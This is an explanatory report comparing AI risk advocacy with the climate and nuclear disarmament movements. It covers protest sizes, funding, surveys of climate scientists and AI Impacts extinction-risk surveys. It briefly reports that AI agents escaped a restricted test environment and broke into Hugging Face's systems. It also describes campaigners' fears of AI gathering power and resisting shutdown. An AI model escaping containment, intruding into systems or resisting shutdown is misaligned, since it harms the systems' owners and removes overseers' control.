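# AI risk advocacy compared with the climate and nuclear disarmament movements: scientific consensus, timing and mobilisation

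## What is the AI risk movement, and why is it compared with the climate movement?

The AI risk movement consists of the groups and people campaigning publicly to slow, pause or restrict the development of advanced AI because its effects could be catastrophic. Its first protests, in 2023, were very small, but by November 2026 it could organise rallies in about twenty cities on one day. Many of its organisers model it on the climate movement, which a few of them helped to build. Critics object that AI campaigners lack the scientific consensus that climate campaigners had, meaning broad agreement on a stated claim among researchers in the relevant field.

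Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, might follow soon after. Campaigners argue that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. They fear that if its goals differed from those of the people around it, it could gather power to pursue them, resist attempts to switch it off and, at worst, kill everyone. That last possibility is called extinction risk from AI; the wider term "existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of human control. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, a 33-year-old marcher who gave only his first name, Chris, told a reporter in London that the idea was "incredibly science fiction", then asked for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems.

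Such a moratorium, or pause, would halt the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems but leave those already in use running. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes the version proposed by the American group Stop the AI Race, in which researchers would move from making models stronger to building narrower applications and making AI safer, and the halt would also bind Chinese developers. PauseAI, the largest international group, also wants an international pause. Its leaders da Rui and Fournes concede in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a pause by one party alone is no long-term answer, and they call for a global treaty with means of verification and a standing body to enforce it. Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní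 výkon* reports a more detailed proposal from the group's Czech branch, in which an agency modelled on nuclear oversight would license large training runs and could block models stronger than GPT-5. Governments might also restrict the publication of new training algorithms and the manufacture of chips.

### Some terms from the study of social movements

Mobilisation means getting people who share a concern to act on it together, such as by bringing people who worry about AI to a march. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, whichever side they take on it. A Lupa.cz reporter watching a small crowd in Prague remarked that Czechs need to solve the cost of housing first. Someone could agree with every speech that day and still think housing should come first.

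Political opportunity covers the conditions outside a movement, such as divided elites or powerful allies, that make protest more likely to grow or succeed. In September 2026, on the day campaigners stood outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Framing is the choice of which problem, cause and remedy a message puts first. In 2026, people carried a placard through London that read "AI is an extinction threat" and a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", which frame the same technology in different ways.

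The inside game means seeking change through expert advice, lobbying and jobs in companies or government instead of public pressure. For example, a researcher might join a government institute to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

### From the inside game to the street

People who worried about extinction risk from AI first took jobs at AI companies, advised governments or worked at think tanks, and most of them still do. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits these insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its Act. *AI is on the march*, a report for the research group Social Change Lab, describes most advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving"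 and cut off from the wider public (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025, quoted in Transformer).

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023. Its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, consisted of two people: Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. A year later the protests were still small, but they had spread widely. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported them in thirteen countries, including Brazil and Norway. Recruitment was slow, even among people likely to agree. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, explained her small crowds by saying that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

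In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, the UK and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that he had followed Gandhi's example and that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, because a company can ignore people who come for a day. He later founded Stop the AI Race. Climate activists in several countries had also fasted in recent years, but they wanted governments to listen, whereas the AI hunger strikers addressed companies directly.

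In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. They thus place the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas critics of the movement want scientific agreement on the danger before anyone stops.

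A new British group, Pull the Plug, appeared around the start of 2026. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. On 28 February 2026, Pull the Plug marched with PauseAI from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, past Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a mixed crowd. A graduate in computational intelligence was mainly concerned about human extinction, three picture-book makers feared for their livelihood, and many others brought up data centres' water and energy use. Afterwards, the marchers sat down in small groups to discuss their fears.

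Stop the AI Race held its first protest in March. In July, a coalition including Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and the more confrontational group Stop AI marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Earlier protests at OpenAI had ended in arrests. Police closed streets for the July march, according to *San Francisco*, published by the German far-left site Rote Fahne News.

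In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Social movement researchers call events like these trigger events, meaning sudden events that draw attention to an issue and bring in new people. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. These figures come from a report that Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* carries and that srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits to the Guardian. Foot says tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, but gives no source. He may be counting everyone who left a name,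 not just volunteers.

Other groups organised protests in the same period. A new American non-profit, Irreplaceable, launched in late August, and on 20 October it led a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses to "freeze" AI. On 14 November Stop the AI Race rallied in some twenty cities to ask Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet, for a treaty banning superintelligence. *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (Africanews, 2026) reports that protesters gathered outside Anthropic again after the company went public, this time with signs against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to make themselves more capable. On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, and Pull the Plug has called another London march for 5 December.

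### How many people, and how much money

The movement remains small by the standards of street politics, and the counts are rough.

| Date | Event | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest, London | a few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | March past AI company offices, London | 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer, the second figure from Pull the Plug |
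| July 2026 | March past AI company offices, San Francisco | over 200; about 350 | Hindustan Times; Rote Fahne News |
| 31 August 2026 | PauseAI rally, Prague | a few dozen at most | Lupa.cz |
| 14 November 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco and Paris | about 150; about 100 | La Nación |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK march, London | "hundreds" | Anews |

The November figures come from an AFP news agency report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, and from Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The table's two counts for the February march need not conflict, since Pull the Plug included everyone who came at any point, including to the assembly. PauseAI uses 300, and the lowest estimate is a couple of hundred. A volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines*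 (2026) that she had marched with "thousands", far more than any other count. For July, the lower figure is more trustworthy because it comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, while Rote Fahne News gives no basis for its 350.

The organisers of the People's Climate March in New York in September 2014 counted more than 300,000 people, between 600 and 1,000 times the size of the London march of February 2026, depending on which of the two counts in the table is used. But the AI risk movement is only three years old, and going from two people to 300 in that time is fast growth. The autumn of 2026 should worry its organisers more. Attention had never been higher and volunteers were arriving at several times the old rate, yet the San Francisco rally in November was smaller than the one in July, and "hundreds" in London need not mean more than in February. About two dozen people came when Stop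 the AI Race gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco in the month of Coxon's warning (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that about two dozen also stood outside OpenAI during the October walkout, though that was one site among many. The protests now reach more places, but the evidence that each of them is bigger is weak.

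PauseAI has little money. Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, for groups in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. They were asking for donations, so they had reason to present the organisation as both effective and poor, and they warned that its funds would last only until October 2026. Its groups were still active after that date. The Guardian's autumn figures put them in 17 countries, and the French and British groups both marched in November. National groups can protest with very little money, however, so the marches don't show whether the central organisation found a new funder. An opposing network of political funds, which backs pro-AI candidates in the United States, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, over 160 times PauseAI's three-year total.

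Some of the newer groups have more money, or at least more visible staff. Pull the Plug has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. The article is hostile to Irreplaceable, and stresses that the group has not named its donors and has ties to the Center for AI Safety, an established research and advocacy organisation. It also repeats the charge of astroturfing, which means paying to create the appearance of a popular movement. Campaigns commonly pay organisers, so doing so does not prove the charge, but secrecy about donors makes it harder to answer.

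### Who compares it with the climate movement

People have compared AI risk advocacy with climate activism almost since the AI protests began. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel argued that activism had been the right response to climate change in 1970, even though no one had a complete plan for solving it, and that AI safety advocates should copy what worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". His argument is useful against people who refuse to campaign until someone has a solution, but less so against people who doubt that the danger is real. People with that doubt are the ones who raise the question of scientific consensus.

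*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 essay by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence, names five things that a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and political opportunities. By its account, the climate movement had all five by 2019 and took off with Greta Thunberg's school strike and Extinction Rebellion's disruption of central London, while AI had scattered grievances and no figure like Thunberg. The list is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and it is easier to apply to movements that have already succeeded than to use to predict the next one. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the group's longer report, told Transformer that the climate movement's mix of tactics, from street protest to activist shareholding in energy companies, works because its groups share the overall goal of slowing and reversing the heating of the planet. Despite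 their many disagreements, she said, that goal keeps the movement coherent enough to appeal to large numbers of people. She was unsure whether the many groups with complaints about AI could ever settle on one such goal.

Other AI groups have taken ideas and people from the climate movement. Pull the Plug wants the British government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions. Extinction Rebellion makes a similar demand about climate, and its volunteer at the February march related the whole event to her group's three slogans, "Tell the Truth", "Act Now" and "Decide Together". Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists, some of them veterans of the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Sunrise, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch as partners. In Prague, PauseAI's students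 called their rally "Monday for Future", after Thunberg's Fridays for Future, and hoped for 500 people.

Climate veterans who campaign on AI do not always focus on extinction. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes the group as concerned with industries, communities and the environment, and as not anti-AI. Its call for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, discusses surveillance, copyright and data centres but does not mention human extinction. Such a group belongs only partly to the AI risk movement. Lurken says that campaigners can talk about present harms together with less likely but very serious ones. Supporters of a pause disagree about whether a coalition on those terms would help or hurt their case.

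Campaigners see problems to avoid in the climate movement as well as successes to copy. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says his early work in environmental policy taught him never to let an industry set the story. He is also determined to avoid the party-political split that developed over climate change in the United States. Miller thinks his own demand is easier to meet, since a pause would only require companies not to build the next generation of AI, and nobody would have to give up energy. He also takes encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, cited nuclear weapons in February as proof that states can choose to cooperate. In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research centre that has long warned of extinction, published a draft treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

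Miller says that "many of the world's top scientists" agree about the risk. Climate campaigners could claim wider scientific agreement by the time they held mass protests. According to Social Change Lab, scientists had given increasingly desperate warnings for decades before Thunberg began her protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018.

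## How did climate scientists reach agreement, and how was it measured?

When people say that climate scientists agree, they may mean that the planet is warming, that human activity is the main cause, or that the consequences will be catastrophic. Scientists took about a century to agree on the warming and its cause, and still disagree about how bad the consequences will be. They calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide long before anyone could show that it had warmed the planet.

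### From Arrhenius to the Charney report

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would raise global temperatures by 5 to 6°C. He thought the doubling would take 3,000 years of burning fossil fuels. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar published the first analysis to show a long-term warming trend. He attributed the trend to carbon dioxide from fuel and thought warming would be beneficial. Most meteorologists doubted his explanation, partly because they expected the oceans to absorb the extra gas.

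Scientists were unsure whether carbon dioxide was building up in the air until 1957, when Charles David Keeling began measuring it in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from local sources of pollution. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) reports that by 1965 he had found an unmistakable rise, much faster than Arrhenius had assumed. That year, a panel advising President Johnson warned that emissions could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" climate change by 2000. The panel also calculated that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air, which meant that nature was absorbing the gas overall and could not be the source of the increase. But according to the climate scientist Rahmstorf (2015), the panel could not say how much temperatures would rise, because it lacked good enough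 models and computers.

In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess existing climate models. In their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, they estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. They looked for any overlooked effect that could reduce the warming to almost nothing and found none. They were much less sure about timing, since the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, and they could not predict how the climate of particular regions would change. They worried that, because of the delay, people might see no clear sign of warming until a large change was already inevitable. The panel agreed that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but nobody had yet detected this effect in the temperature record.

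### Did scientists predict cooling in the 1970s?

Some opponents of climate policy say that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. If they had, their later agreement on warming would count for less, because experts would have agreed on a wrong prediction only decades earlier.

The story that scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling has some basis. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere, and some researchers suspected that dust and smoke from industry were blocking sunlight. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in such particles could trigger an ice age. Critics soon found that the two had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. Newsweek ran its much-quoted article "The cooling world" in 1975. By 1978 James Hansen and colleagues had tested a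 climate model against the cooling that followed a volcanic eruption in Bali, and concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence.

Peterson and colleagues searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 that were relevant to the climate of the coming decades. They found 44 that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that were neutral. By 1983, other researchers had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times. The gap in the number of papers widened over the period. About half a dozen warming papers and three cooling papers had appeared by 1971, but 31 warming papers and two cooling papers appeared from 1975 onwards.

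The count has limits. Peterson and his co-authors added papers by following up references, so nobody could repeat their search exactly, and they classed a paper as predicting warming even if it only estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. But they applied the same rule to papers on particles and cooling, and a bias large enough to hide a consensus on cooling is hard to imagine. A 1977 survey of 24 leading climatologists also found that they leaned towards expecting slight warming. *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (Kirtley, 2018) defends the count against later attempts to revive the story of a cooling consensus. Still, with 20 neutral papers out of 71, the 1970s literature is better described as leaning towards warming than as showing a consensus on it.

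### Hansen's testimony and the IPCC

On 23 June 1988, during a hot, dry American summer, Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not natural variation. He said the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. His testimony made front pages. Many of his colleagues accepted that greenhouse gases would warm the planet but thought it was too soon to claim that the effect had been detected.

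Later that year two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Every few years, hundreds of scientists review the published evidence for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. Its reports therefore contain conclusions that a large group of experts could all accept under scrutiny from governments with opposing interests.

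| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could still be natural; clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (at least a 66% chance) |
| 2007 | The same conclusion, now very likely (over 90%) |
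| 2013 | Humans are extremely likely to be the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Humans have unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

The IPCC called the warming itself unequivocal in 2007 but took another 14 years to use the same word about the human contribution. Scientists continued to dispute how much warming to expect. In 2013 the IPCC still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely result of doubling carbon dioxide, the same range as Charney's panel, and it did not narrow the range to 2.5 to 4°C until 2021.

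### Surveys of scientists

The simplest way to measure agreement is to survey scientists. In 1991 Gallup polled 400 members of two American scientific societies, one for geophysicists and one for meteorologists. About two-thirds said that human-caused warming was under way, about a tenth said it was not, and the rest were unsure. From 1996 Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch repeatedly asked climate scientists how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that climate change was mostly due to human activity. The average answer moved from slightly on the doubting side of the midpoint in 1996 to the agreeing side by 2003. But the 2003 survey was online and its password reached a mailing list of climate sceptics, so nobody could be certain who had answered.

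Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman's 2009 survey produced one of the first of several 97% figures. They asked Earth scientists whether human activity was "a significant factor" in changing global temperatures, and 82% of 3,146 respondents said yes. Among the 77 who specialised in climate and mostly published on it, 97% said yes. In the comments under Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust*, a critic objects that the 97% figure rests on 77 people, and another commenter replies that they belonged to a much larger sample in which agreement rose with expertise. Both are right, but the group of specialists was small, and respondents could call human activity "a significant factor" without thinking it the main one.

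Surveys also depend on who replies. Gavin and Eric (2010) say in *What do climate scientists think?*, an article on a blog run by climate scientists, that attempts to measure consensus have repeatedly had trouble getting scientists to respond. This is one reason other researchers turned to publications.

### Counting papers, and the 97%

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers that matched the phrase "global climate change". She found that 75% supported the consensus explicitly or implicitly, 25% took no position and none disagreed. She counted papers about the effects of climate change or ways to limit it as implicit support.

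The best-known count, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, came nine years later. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". After they removed those that were irrelevant, not peer-reviewed or without an abstract, 11,944 remained. Two volunteers independently rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal.

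| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | left out |
| Reject | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Cook's team set aside the 7,930 abstracts that took no position on whether humans are causing global warming. Of the remaining 4,014, 3,896 endorsed the view that they are, which gives the 97% figure. That figure is therefore a share of the abstracts that took a position, not of all climate papers. About a third of all the abstracts endorsed the consensus, but this doesn't mean that only a third of scientists accept it. A paper on measuring polar ice has no reason to discuss what causes warming, and authors rarely restate what their readers already accept. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own full papers, more than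 half of the papers whose abstracts took no position were rated as endorsing the consensus. Of the 1,381 self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed it, although only 14% of the authors contacted replied.

The main criticism, made by the economist Friedman (2014) in *A climate falsehood you can check for*, is that the 3,896 abstracts combine three categories, only one of which requires humans to be the main cause of warming. The other two include abstracts that only say or imply that emissions contribute to warming. One of the team's examples of an implicit endorsement is a statement that storing carbon in soil is important for limiting climate change. In a breakdown of the data on the economics website Econlib, 64 abstracts explicitly attribute most of the warming to humans, 922 explicitly endorse human-caused warming without giving a share, and 2,910 endorse it implicitly. Those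 64 are 0.5% of all 11,944 abstracts.

Members of Cook's team reply on Skeptical Science that most abstracts do not estimate the human share of warming, and that this calculation wrongly counts those abstracts as disagreeing. They say the fair comparison is among abstracts that do estimate the share. They count 75 of these, of which 65 (87%) say that humans caused most of the warming. Of the 237 full papers whose authors said they had estimated the share, 228 (96%) agreed.

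Friedman is right that the 97% measures agreement that humans contribute to warming. Cook's team made this easy to misread by introducing their study as a test of whether humans are causing most of the warming. Still, the data don't suggest that experts are divided. Counting only explicit statements, 986 abstracts endorse human-caused warming and 24 reject it. The 87% is based on few abstracts, so the IPCC's assessments are better evidence that humans are the main cause.

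Other critics questioned the raters, who were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, and who accepted the consensus themselves. They initially disagreed on a third of their ratings of whether an abstract endorsed it. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, Cook wanted the result partly to persuade people, because he believes the public will not support action if they think scientists disagree. The economist Richard Tol complained in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) that the team had not tested for differences between raters or explained how it kept them independent. Scientists who rated their own papers judged that they endorsed the consensus more often than the volunteers had judged from the abstracts, which partly answers this complaint. Tol has said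 he has no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

A study's figures can depend heavily on how it classifies papers that take no position. When Cook's team rated papers from the same search and years as Oreskes, they found that 28% endorsed the consensus, while she had found 75%, because they recorded "no position" more often. Neither study found any rejections among these papers. In 2021 Mark Lynas and two colleagues took a random sample of papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones among 2,718. They counted papers with no position as part of the consensus and reported a figure of over 99%. Excluding those papers, as Cook's team had done, still gave over 99%.

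### Citation networks and the date of agreement

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman developed a method of measuring consensus by mapping which papers cite which, so that no one has to judge what a paper means. They assumed that scientists mostly cite work they agree with. Papers on each side of a dispute therefore form separate clusters, which merge as the dispute ends. Shwed and Bearman measured how strongly the citation network was divided into these clusters in each period. They tried the method on questions that scientists had settled, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does.

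*Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, an article in The Conversation by members of Cook's team, dates agreement that humans are causing climate change to the early 1990s. Researchers then moved on to narrower questions, such as how clouds behave in a warming climate. Agreement that smoking causes cancer took decades longer to settle after the first evidence appeared, partly because tobacco companies paid for misleading research that journals published.

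The early 1990s seem too early a date for open agreement. In 1990 the IPCC still thought that the warming might be natural, and in 1991 a third of the scientists in Gallup's poll would not say that humans were causing it. A citation map can show that researchers no longer form rival camps, but not how confident they are or exactly what they accept. It may also miss scattered dissenters. *Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2023) found that scientists who reject the consensus do not form a coherent network of their own. The IPCC's 2001 conclusion is a safer marker of agreement that humans were the main cause, and it still came 13 years before the People's Climate March in New York.

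### Catastrophe and extinction

Scientists agree much less about how severe the effects will be. In a survey that Stephen Farnsworth and Robert Lichter published in 2012, 84% of 489 American scientists said human-induced warming was occurring. Respondents also rated its likely effects over the next 50 to 100 years on a scale from trivial to catastrophic. According to a commenter on Skeptical Science, 41% chose 8 or more out of 10, 44% chose 4 to 7, and 13% chose 3 or less. Fewer than half of them did climate research, so specialists might answer differently.

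The IPCC warns that other species may go extinct, but it has never forecast human extinction. In 2022 it estimated that 3 to 14% of the land species it had assessed would probably face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5°C of warming, and up to 48% at 5°C. It expects more people to die from heat, hunger and disease. Its chair, Jim Skea, said in 2023 that the world would not end if warming passed 1.5°C, though it would be more dangerous.

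Critics who ask AI campaigners for a scientific consensus on extinction are asking for something that climate campaigners never had. Climate campaigners did not need that consensus, because they could argue for cutting emissions from the agreed fact that people were warming the planet and from well-studied harms far short of extinction. The case for pausing AI depends much more on the worst outcome.

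Some researchers think that climate science has neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists should investigate whether climate change could lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction, because so little research on this existed. They did not claim that extinction was likely.

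## What do AI experts agree on about extinction risk?

Most AI researchers think AI will probably not wipe out humanity. But in the largest surveys, the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5 to 10%.

Individual estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom), vary far more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but set no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming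 no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would make no sense because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

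### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its third survey, in October 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied.

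The group asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes two other versions of the question, which were randomly assigned to other respondents. One asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%. The other asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, and its median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The higher median for this narrower question suggests many respondents had no settled figure in mind.

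AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The table's 2024 figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% of about 20,000 | 10% of 19,874 |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
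| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. About a quarter gave at least 25%.

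These answers are almost two years old and predate the Hugging Face attack. In a smaller survey from October 2026 by the technology site Cybernews, a little over four in ten of 103 AI researchers put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). This gives no sign of a sudden jump since the earlier answers, but it is weak evidence about any trend because the sample is small and "catastrophe" covers more than extinction.

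### How wording and non-response affect the answers

Researchers give very different answers to questions that seem almost the same. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but did not give them the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2098. The gap was wider in 2023, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap.

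Estimates of the probability of extinction may be just as unstable. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which other researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. This is a reasonable response to the claim that respondents mistyped tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that they hold a stable view.

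The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. AI Impacts included both because either would effectively end humanity. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 or 10% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes. Campaigners who say half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction are therefore overstating the result.

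Researchers who worry about AI might also be more willing to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is the best evidence against a large bias, because they had no obvious reason to take part out of fear. Some bias may remain, since people who consider such forecasts worthless may not have taken part. Of twelve people who explained why they had declined the 2024 survey, two said they wanted to avoid what such research might lead to, including campaigns to slow AI down.

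Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions. It also reported critics' concern that speculation about the distant future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because someone can think that a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

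### Why a median of 10% is not like the 97% in climate science

The 97% figure in climate science measures endorsement of a finding. The median in the AI Impacts surveys is the middle of a wide range of guesses about something that has never happened, so a median of 5 or 10% does not mean that 5 or 10% of researchers expect extinction, or that most of them endorse any particular claim. Most respondents would presumably have said no if AI Impacts had asked a yes-or-no question about whether AI will cause extinction.

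AI researchers do not agree on the probability of extinction. A quarter of them give at least 25%, while half give less than 10%. A consensus on the probability is possible in principle, but estimates would have to cluster and researchers would have to be able to say which evidence supported them. Climate scientists have something like this in their range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which is based on physics and on models tested against measured temperatures. AI researchers have no equivalent method for estimating extinction risk.

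Still, people do not usually wait until a disaster is likely before acting to prevent it. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says that respondents' guesses are rough and should prompt more careful study of the problem. She thinks their one clear use is to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the surveys do show that some are.

### Catastrophes smaller than extinction

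Experts agree more readily on risks that are nearer and less extreme. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment.

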